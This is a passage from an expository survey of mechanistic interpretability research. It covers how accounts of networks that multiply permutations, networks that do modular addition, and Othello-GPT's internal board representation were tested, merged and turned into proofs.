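A real boundary between groups may point to a variable that the high-level models lack. In their logic task, o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3, Li and colleagues had found two groups for the answer, o5, that differed in whether "o1 and o2" was true. They therefore made "o1 and o2" a new variable, o4, and searched for it. They found one place in layer 7 that carried it almost perfectly.

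An earlier place, in layer 5, carried o4 only partly. When Li and colleagues divided the inputs again by which swaps succeeded there, the groups differed in their value of o1. These two rounds produced a model in which o1 and o2 determine o4, and o4 and o3 determine the answer. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). The final model applies to all the inputs and no longer needs a switch, because it includes the variable that had separated the groups. The method worked on a small task with a known formula, and Li and colleagues expect it to be harder to use when many variables interact.

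### Two models on the same input

Pîslar and colleagues combine high-level models by specifying which one holds for which input. This does not show that two models hold together on one input, because activating one model's variable empties the other models' variables. It seems the wrong way to combine the models for X + Y and Z, since both could be correct at once. A joint model would have P = X + Y, Q = Z and O = P + Q. The joint intervention described earlier, which should give 9 + 7 = 16, would test it.

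Distributed alignment search can already swap several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues did this with both comparisons in their network, taking each from its own source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as dividing a rotated activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that does not affect behaviour. Pîslar and colleagues searched for each variable separately and reused the resulting alignments in their combined models. The 256 directions for X + Y may therefore overlap with the 256 for Z. If they do, combining the two findings would require a new search.

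Causal models can also be merged without a switch. In *One Model to Rule Them All*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) define a standard way to join causal models that share a part. The result contains both models, with the shared part included only once. Their work concerns causal models in general and does not determine which part of a network two findings share. Determining this for the adding network would take an experiment that changes X + Y and Z together. Some language models use several mechanisms at once to answer a single question, and a switch that activates only one of them cannot describe how they interact.

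## Networks that multiply group elements and the merger of two rival accounts

The partial models that Pîslar and colleagues combined apply to different inputs. For small networks trained to multiply group elements, researchers instead reached rival accounts, each meant to cover every input. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that these networks multiply matrices (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023). Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks sort elements into blocks (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found a structure that accounts for much of what both teams had seen (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

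### Multiplying permutations

A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it combines with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. A product of three elements is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

The six ways to rearrange three objects A, B and C form a group called S₃. Let x swap A and B, and let y send A to B, B to C and C to A. The product xy means doing y first and then x. Under xy, A goes to B and back to A, B goes to C and stays there, and C goes to A and then to B, so xy swaps B and C. The product yx swaps A and C instead, so the order matters.

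The three teams mainly studied S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives x and y and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and has to work out the rest. It has one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons, and each neuron i has a list of weights lᵢ for the left input, a list rᵢ for the right input and a list uᵢ for the answer. The score of an answer z is

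score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

and some versions add a constant for each answer. The two inputs meet only inside the ReLU, so an explanation has to describe how this step gets from x and y to xy.

### Matrices that multiply like permutations

A representation assigns each group element g a matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S₃, these can be 3×3 permutation matrices, in which the column for A has a 1 in the row for the position A moves to. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the number of objects that stay in place. It is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap, and 0 for a permutation that moves all three objects.

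S₅ has seven irreducible representations, which are representations that do not split into smaller ones. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices and is what remains of the 5×5 permutation matrices after removing the part that is the same for every permutation.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

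1. It looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y) in its input weights.
2. It multiplies them in the hidden layer to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is greatest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In their main network, almost all of the input weights lay in 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, those spanned by the entries of the sign and standard matrices. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with an approximation based on these traces reduced the network's loss (a measure of its error) by 70%. The researchers could also recover ρ(xy) from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the directions that carry the standard matrix of xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) had no effect.

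The researchers found the same pattern in seven groups and two kinds of network, although networks trained on the same group often used different representations. The evidence is weakest for the multiplication itself. They worked out how the neurons multiply two signs, which takes only a few ReLUs, but they only expected the network to do something similar for larger matrices.

### Blocks of permutations

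The two permutations in S₃ that leave C in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Multiplying both by a permutation outside the subgroup gives another pair, called a coset. The permutations in a coset either all send C to the same place or all send the same object to C's place, depending on which side one multiplies from.

Stander and colleagues found that neurons use such blocks to test simple properties of the product. For example, one neuron might test whether xy sends A to C. The right input y sends A to some position p, and the left input x sends some position q to C, so xy sends A to C exactly when p = q. Suppose the neuron gives A, B and C the values 1, 0 and −1. Its left weight is the value of q and its right weight is minus the value of p, so the two weights add up to zero exactly when xy sends A to C.

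With the x and y above, p is B and q is C, so the sum is −1 − 0 = −1, and xy does not send A to C. The ReLU turns this negative sum into 0, so the network needs other neurons to detect it, for example one with the signs reversed. When a neuron fires, it lowers the scores of all candidate permutations that send A to C. For five objects, there are 25 questions about whether xy sends one particular object to another, and together their answers identify xy. Other neurons use other subgroups in a similar way.

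The evidence comes from 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the permutations of six objects. For each neuron, the researchers searched all subgroups for the one whose cosets best sorted its input weights. They scored the neuron by dividing the sum of the variances within the cosets by the total variance, so a score of 0 means the weights are constant on each coset. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, most of them below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

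They then tested the account's predictions by changing the networks. For example, reversing the sign of all the left weights should ruin the cancellation, but reversing the signs of both the left and right weights should preserve it. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then fire for negative sums too. All of these predictions were correct.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

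Stander and colleagues argued that their account replaces the one based on representations. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the network looks up matrices or multiplies them. They also pointed out that the representation-based account does not predict weights that are constant on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had seen the input weights cluster into cosets in a plot, but they were unsure whether this meant anything because the plotting method involves randomness.

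The traces also fit the coset account. Suppose the network scores an answer z by counting the objects that z and xy send to the same position. This count equals the number of objects that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of its permutation matrix. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link. Scores that correlate with traces are therefore no evidence that the network has multiplied matrices.

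Even recovering ρ(xy) from the hidden layer does not show which account is correct. If a product sends A to C, the neuron described above has zero activation for every input pair with that product. Otherwise, its average activation over those pairs is the same positive number wherever the product sends A. The part of its activation that depends only on xy therefore encodes one entry of the permutation matrix of xy, and other neurons encode the remaining entries. A researcher can read the whole matrix from the layer even though no step multiplied two matrices.

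One can also calculate how the variance of such a neuron should divide. The middle column below shows what Chughtai and colleagues measured in their main network, for neurons that use the standard representation. The last column shows the calculated division, assuming five evenly spaced values as in Stander and colleagues' S₅ example.

| Part of the activation that depends on | Measured | Calculated for a coset neuron |
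|---|---|---|
| x alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| y alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| xy alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| anything else | 12.1% | 10.6% |

Unevenly spaced values would give different shares, so the close match may be partly luck. But the match shows that the coset account can explain measurements made to support its rival. The coset account also explains why only 11% of the variance concerns the product, which is surprising for a layer that supposedly computes ρ(xy).

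The coset account is also incomplete, because cosets alone do not explain why each neuron in these networks uses a single irreducible representation with no constant part. Weights that are constant on cosets usually mix several irreducible representations, and in general they include a constant part.

### A structure from which both findings follow

Wu and colleagues looked at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the weights come from a small set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. Multiplying the vectors in this set by any matrix of the representation only rearranges them. For example, the standard representation of S₃ consists of the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which rearrange its three corners. For S₅, the corresponding set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

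For each pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, there is a neuron (or several that act as one) with the weights

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,  r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

up to a scaling factor. Here a is a fixed direction that all these neurons share. In the S₃ example, the question "does xy send A to C?" corresponds to taking corner A as b′ and corner C as b. The values 1, 0 and −1 are the positions of the three corners along a.

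Nine neurons, one for each question, are enough to solve S₃. An answer z loses points for each of its three moves, such as sending A to C, by the amount that the neuron for that move fires. For the x and y above, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer, the scores are:

| Answer z | Score |
|---|---|
| swaps B and C (correct) | 0 |
| sends A to B, B to C and C to A | −1 |
| sends A to C, C to B and B to A | −1 |
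| swaps A and B | −2 |
| swaps A and C | −2 |
| leaves everything in place | −2 |

For any answer, the sums inside its three ReLUs add up to zero, so a negative sum always comes with a positive one in another ReLU. The network therefore doesn't need extra neurons with reversed signs here. The same six scores appear for every other pair of inputs, assigned to different answers, because the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

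Both earlier findings about the weights follow directly from the form above. The weights are combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, because all permutations that send a vector of the set to the same place have the same weight. Wu and colleagues prove that any single list of input weights with both properties has this form, so for one list the new description is equivalent to the two old ones together. The new description also specifies how a neuron's three lists fit together and how different neurons share the direction a.

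This structure also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. The standard representation and its product with the sign representation both use 4×4 matrices, yet Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the product's has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. The 6×6 representation, which none of their 50 networks learned, would need 20 vectors and 400 neurons, far more than the 128 available.

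### What the merger corrects

The second step of the matrix account, in which Chughtai and colleagues described the network as multiplying matrices, is correct only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. For the other representations, the hidden layer does contain ρ(xy), and the output depends on it, but the neurons compute it by comparing positions along a direction.

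The coset account is incomplete. Wu and colleagues point out that many different weights would cancel when the product lies in the right coset. Some of these would also nearly cancel when it doesn't, causing the network to make mistakes. The account also gives too little detail about the answer weights and omits the constant added to each answer, which is large in practice.

They also show that the interventions supporting the coset account are weak evidence. They repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where sums start again from 0 after 52. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The interventions had similar effects anyway:

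| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one side | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

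The networks modulo 53 trained for less time, which may explain their lower accuracy under noise. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them does little to confirm it, because networks without cosets pass them too. Flexible alignments raised the same problem, because they also fit untrained language models.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail. They adopted a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs through the network establishes its accuracy on S₅, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof, just as knowing that a shape is symmetrical saves measuring both halves.

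The proof comes from a program, the verifier, that takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Bi-equivariance makes this gap the same for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough.
3. It calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, using the differences between their weights and activations.
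4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is greater than this possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

In the S₃ example, the margin is 1. If each real score can differ from the idealised one by at most 0.4, the right answer's score can fall by 0.4 and a wrong answer's can rise by 0.4, which still leaves a gap of 0.2. If the scores can differ by 0.6, the verifier can't certify the answer, even if the real network gets it right. The bound therefore remains valid even when the explanation is false, though it may be too loose to be useful.

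The team trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three verifiers:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average of 50.4% combines very different results. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The times exclude the work of finding the explanation, which can take several attempts per network. The ρ-set proof saves only a second and a half for S₅, but the saving grows with the size of the group. S₆ has six times as many elements, so with the same number of neurons, checking every pair would take about 216 times as long and the ρ-set proof about 36 times as long.

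Wu and colleagues do not describe a separate verifier for the matrix account, but they report that they could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. They do not treat the coset verifier's bound of zero as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

Inspecting their own verifier's failures showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the ρ-set account. In some of these, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. With another group, A₅ (the even permutations of five objects), 78% of the networks did not fit.

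### How small errors add up

The coset verifier failed although its idealised networks did have positive margins, because the possible difference from the real network was larger still. Gross and colleagues identify a general form of this problem. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Shorter proofs relied on more of this explanation and guaranteed less:

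| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each fully | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation within the paths | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The explanation leaves out parts of the network that look like noise. For example, attention also depends slightly on the order of the numbers, but removing this dependence changed accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. Experimenters can remove such a part and see that accuracy barely changes, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that the omitted parts lower accuracy as much as possible, unless they can prove that the effect is smaller.

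Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1 to a score, in either direction. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically about 0.3. A proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine has to allow for a total of 1.0. Errors that pass through successive layers can be worse. If each of ten layers could double the error it receives, the worst case grows about a thousandfold. Gross and colleagues consider these compounding errors a key obstacle to short proofs.

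The obstacle matters for joint models too. Ten findings may each describe one part of a network with a small error, and a researcher can list them without working out how the errors interact. But a researcher who combines them into a single model and wants a guarantee for the whole network has to account for every interaction. The group networks have only one hidden layer, so success on them is weak evidence about deeper networks.

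### Clocks and pizzas

Addition modulo a number is also a group, and researchers found two algorithms for it. One, called the clock, places the numbers around a circle and multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to find the angle of their sum. Chughtai and colleagues show that this is the special case of their matrix account in which each representation is a rotation at one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) notes that, for groups in which order matters, matrices with several linked coefficients replace these simple frequencies.

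*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another algorithm, which works inside the circle. It averages the positions of the two inputs and doubles the angle of the result. The point halfway between 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock lies in the direction of 2, and doubling gives 4, which is 1 + 3. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers at some frequency, the two algorithms score an answer c as follows:

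clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks that use the pizza algorithm therefore need several frequencies, so that a pair nearly opposite at one frequency is not nearly opposite at another.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one description for both. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. A prime modulus such as 59 has no proper cosets to use in this way, so the paper uses approximate cosets. In one pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 higher and 4 lower. Neurons with other frequencies respond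 to numbers at other spacings, and together they narrow down the answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

This merger is weaker than the one for permutations. It shows that two kinds of network follow the same general plan, much as Morrison's second kind of unification shows that two phenomena obey the same laws, but the clock and the pizza remain different mechanisms. According to the formulas, if a researcher left each network with a single frequency, the pizza network would fail on opposite numbers and the clock network would not. One can't predict this difference from the common description without adding the details back.

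Merging accounts at a more detailed level requires knowing what the neurons do. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), *The Clock and the Pizza* treated the layer that doubles the angle as a black box and checked its outputs by trying every input. The later paper examines the layer's neurons and finds that they carry out numerical integration. Each neuron responds to the inputs at a slightly different rotation, and summing over many rotations approximates an integral that equals the pizza formula up to a constant.

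### Whether this is a literal reduction

The two findings about weights in S₅ come close to a literal reduction. Both concern the same neurons, which can be located without learning an alignment. Wu and colleagues write each neuron's lists of weights as expressions such as bᵀρ(x)a, and both earlier observations follow from these expressions. Evidence for either observation can therefore support the other through the joint model.

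Strictly, they identify the weights of an idealised network, and the real weights differ a little. Morrison raised a similar objection to identifying a gas with the simplified model physicists use in calculations. Here, though, the verifier bounds the effect of the simplification, at least for the 45 networks with a strong guarantee.

The claims about algorithms hold only after correction. Someone who accepted both papers as written would have believed that the network multiplies large matrices and also that it doesn't. This conflict led Wu and colleagues to look for a single account, which fits van Fraassen's reply to the conjunction argument.

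Two findings can both be true of a network without combining into a joint model. All 100 networks have weights that are constant on cosets and belong to single representations, but in 45 of them the neurons do not fit together in the way the proof needs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum over pairs by a numerical integral, as the networks for modular addition do. If they are right, a model that covers these networks would also make the explanations of group multiplication and modular addition more similar.

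## Othello-GPT and the step from square probes to a board

Wu and colleagues merged two accounts that each covered an entire small network. For Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, each finding covers a single square, and the claim that the network represents the board combines 64 of them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network only on lists of moves to find out whether its activations would contain the board position, which it never receives as input.

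Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but who owns them has to be worked out by tracking the flips.

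### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each move with 512 numbers at each layer. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships. On new games, the top choice of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

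Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from one layer's activation whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. A non-linear probe, which has a small hidden layer, was wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer. The non-linear probe's error rate stayed above 25% on an untrained network, so its flexibility alone did not explain its success on the trained one. They concluded that the representation of the board was essentially non-linear.

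"Emergent World Representations" tested whether the network uses the board state that the probes decode. The experiment adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified a chosen square as holding a different disc. It repeated this in several successive layers, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable positions. For boards that legal play can never produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more convincing because no such positions appeared in the network's training data.

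### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled the discs differently. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were enough:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
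|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains all three results. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = m × t

A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn. If m is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and t is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then colour is the product of m and t. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from an activation that holds m and t along separate directions. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The earlier study correctly found that colour is a non-linear function of the activation, but this does not mean that the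 network represents the board non-linearly.

The failed probe's score fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75% in the table. Empty squares are easy to detect because a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

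They also changed the network's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activation at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This result alone does not favour the new labels, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. The better evidence is that the same directions work on both players' turns, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move. Some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, also attend only to one player's moves.

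*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two sets of labels separately and found nearly the same accuracies. Linear probes worked even on a one-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models and reported that the models learned very similar board features.

### From correct squares to a correct board

The 64 probes all read the same activation, so together they form one map from the activation to a board. This avoids the problem in the gas example, where each report could be true under a different embedding. To test whether the board could also be found elsewhere in the layer, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that a square's probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded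 that the representation is unique. Always answering "empty" would be expected to score 53%, so the accuracy measure may weight the three answers equally. The test also covers only linear copies in one layer. Still, it gives better grounds for combining these findings than the XOR networks did, where several alignments passed.

Errors can still accumulate across squares. If each probe is 99% accurate and their errors are independent, the probability that all 64 are right is

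0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

If errors on different squares are independent, 99.6% accuracy per square gives a probability of about 0.77 that all 64 squares are right. But the errors may not be independent. At 99% accuracy per square, an average of 0.64 squares per board are wrong, and the share of perfect boards could be anywhere from 36%, if no board has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall on the same 1% of boards.

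Nanda and colleagues checked whole boards by looking for the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct. Towards the end of the game, a growing share of positions had no such layer, and accuracy per square also fell. When errors concentrate in late positions, more boards are perfect overall than we would expect if errors were independent, but late boards are less reliable than the average accuracy of 99% would suggest.

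A wrong square often does no harm, because the legality of a move depends only on the squares in line with it. The network can therefore almost always choose a legal move even if many of its boards contain a mistake. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Boards and predictions thus both get worse late in the game, but this does not show that one causes the other.

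Accuracy per square can be misleading. The best non-linear probes of the championship version were right on 90.6% of squares, but if errors were independent, they would get only about 0.2% of boards entirely right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether networks treat different lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board. A network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Cao and colleagues say the championship network predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same position. They infer that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and have an almost perfectly readable board while relying on memorised statistics. Li and colleagues' figures do not support so strong a conclusion, because their championship version fell well short of perfect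 on both measures.

### Shared directions and joint interventions

Even if all 64 probes were perfectly accurate, they could be reading unrelated facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network's directions for the squares could be scattered at random, with other mechanisms tracking the squares' relative positions. Separately trained probes cannot rule this out, because each has its own directions.

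Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure that the squares have in common. Their probe learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f_c for each state c (mine, yours or empty). A linear map turns the activation into a matrix B, and the probe scores each combination as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

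The probe uses the same three state vectors for every square. When each square vector has 52 numbers and each state vector has 2, it reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, whereas the separate linear probes need 98,304. A general compression method that reduced the separate probes to about the same size as this probe reached only 85%. This description has fewer free parameters than the separate probes, so it meets Muller's standard for unifying the 64 findings.

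The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch its own square. The distances between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, this fell to 24%, so the game and the probe account for some of the pattern but not all of it. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network stores squares and states as separate components.

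They also changed several squares at once by adding together the changes for each square, and the network's predictions matched the new board with almost no errors. The two instructions for the unit h = X + Y had failed a test like this because carrying out one interfered with the other. However, for each position, the researchers tried every combination of ten strengths per square, or 1,000 attempts for three squares. If the reported errors come from the best attempt, they show only that some combination works for each position, and there may be no fixed setting that works for all of them.

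All these interventions edit more than one layer. Li and colleagues found that after an edit to a single layer, the next layer could restore the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that this happens because several layers build the board gradually while others are already using it, so a single layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it. An alignment for interventions therefore has to match each square to directions in several layers.

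### Neurons that apply local rules

Other researchers describe Othello-GPT as a large collection of local rules. One of the neurons in an early layer, according to Singh and colleagues, follows a rule about three squares in a row:

If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

The rule is often right, because a disc played on A4 may have trapped those on B4 and C4. But the move may have been legal because of a different line. If D4 is empty, the discs on B4 and C4 have not been flipped, and other parts of the network have to outweigh the rule. If they don't, the mistake can affect three squares at once, which is another reason not to treat the probes' errors as independent.

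In later layers, neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as a diagonal with an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one's own disc. To find such neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues trained decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of the remaining neurons may follow longer rules, since a line can contain more discs than four questions can cover.

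When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the neurons caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The researchers also chose two patterns that could each make a square legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. The probability of playing there fell by 0.057 in positions with that pattern and by 0.031 in positions with only the other one. For the 48 squares furthest from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group of positions and 8% of the second. This suggests that the neurons affect the expected moves, but that in most positions something else keeps the move fairly probable.

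Late in the game, the network may also predict moves without using all of its internal board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they checked only the squares that made each move legal. They suggest that the network uses a simpler method when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. However, changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, reducing the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network seems either to use both methods or to refine an early guess with the board.

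### Looking for squares in a learned dictionary

Probes find the board because researchers train them with labels for each square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders find it without labels. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and compared their features with 128 board properties, one for each of the two kinds of disc on each square.

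They defined two measures, which can disagree. Coverage is the score of the best single feature for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how much of a whole board can be recovered by combining every feature that is at least 95% reliable when active.

Suppose one feature is active only when D4 and E4 are both mine. Whenever it is active, D4 is mine, but it is inactive in every position where D4 is mine and E4 is not. If it is active in 40% of the cases where D4 is mine, its F1 score for D4, which combines reliability with the share of cases found, is 0.57. Coverage would be poor, but with enough such features for other combinations, Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction rule could still recover D4.

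This may help explain why sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Cao and colleagues cite this result from a 2024 report. It is compatible with linear probes being able to read the board, because the autoencoders may divide the same activation into patterns of several squares rather than one feature per square.

### One model with both a board and local rules

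Whether the board and the rules are compatible depends on what "represents the board" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have converged on a modest definition of a world model, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state behind the data. The definition does not require the network to compute that state by a general method. On this reading, the board supplies the variables of a high-level model and the local rules supply its steps:

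1. A square is occupied if it is in the centre or in the list of moves.
2. Many local rules about moves and occupied squares together determine whether each disc is mine or yours.
3. A pattern is present if an empty square, one or more of your discs and one of mine lie in a line, in that order.
4. A move is legal if at least one pattern starts at its square.

The probes' success follows from steps 1 and 2, and the two kinds of rule neuron follow from steps 2 and 3. Step 4 may explain why switching off one pattern's neurons often leaves a move probable, since a third line could make the same move legal. The model also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from moves that would be legal only for the other player. These two kinds of move differ in which player owns which discs, which the network has to track for step 3.

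The joint model requires that the rule neurons use the same board that the probes read. Replacing neurons with trees does not establish this, because the trees received the true board and not the network's own version. Two other results are more relevant. Trees given the probes' readings did about as well as trees given the true board. The neurons' input weights also line up with the probe directions for particular squares, and the trees tended to select those same squares. Researchers can identify this kind of link between findings by reading the weights, although in a network of this size it covers only part of each neuron's input.

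Stronger versions of both claims conflict. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the game as a process that updates the board after every move, and its bridge principles use that update rule to connect a list of moves to a board. Othello-GPT cannot compute each board from the previous one because, as Nanda and colleagues note, that would take about 60 layers and the network has eight. It is therefore wrong to take "represents the board" to include this procedure. It is just as wrong to say that the network has only local rules and no board, because the rules for legal moves depend on the state of the squares.

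The four steps also omit any shortcut for late positions and the circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Singh and colleagues cite *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* for these circuits, which their trees do not capture. The model is therefore best supported for the middle of the game, where the probes are accurate and the correct board usually appears before the correct moves.

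Success at predicting moves also provides little evidence of how the network would use the board in a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes testing this by repeatedly fitting a network to small artificial datasets and examining how it extends them to new cases. For Othello, one could label a few positions by whether Black has more discs, fit the network to those labels, and check whether it gives the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. A network that used its squares only to find legal moves might instead group together different boards with the same legal moves, and it could still predict moves well.

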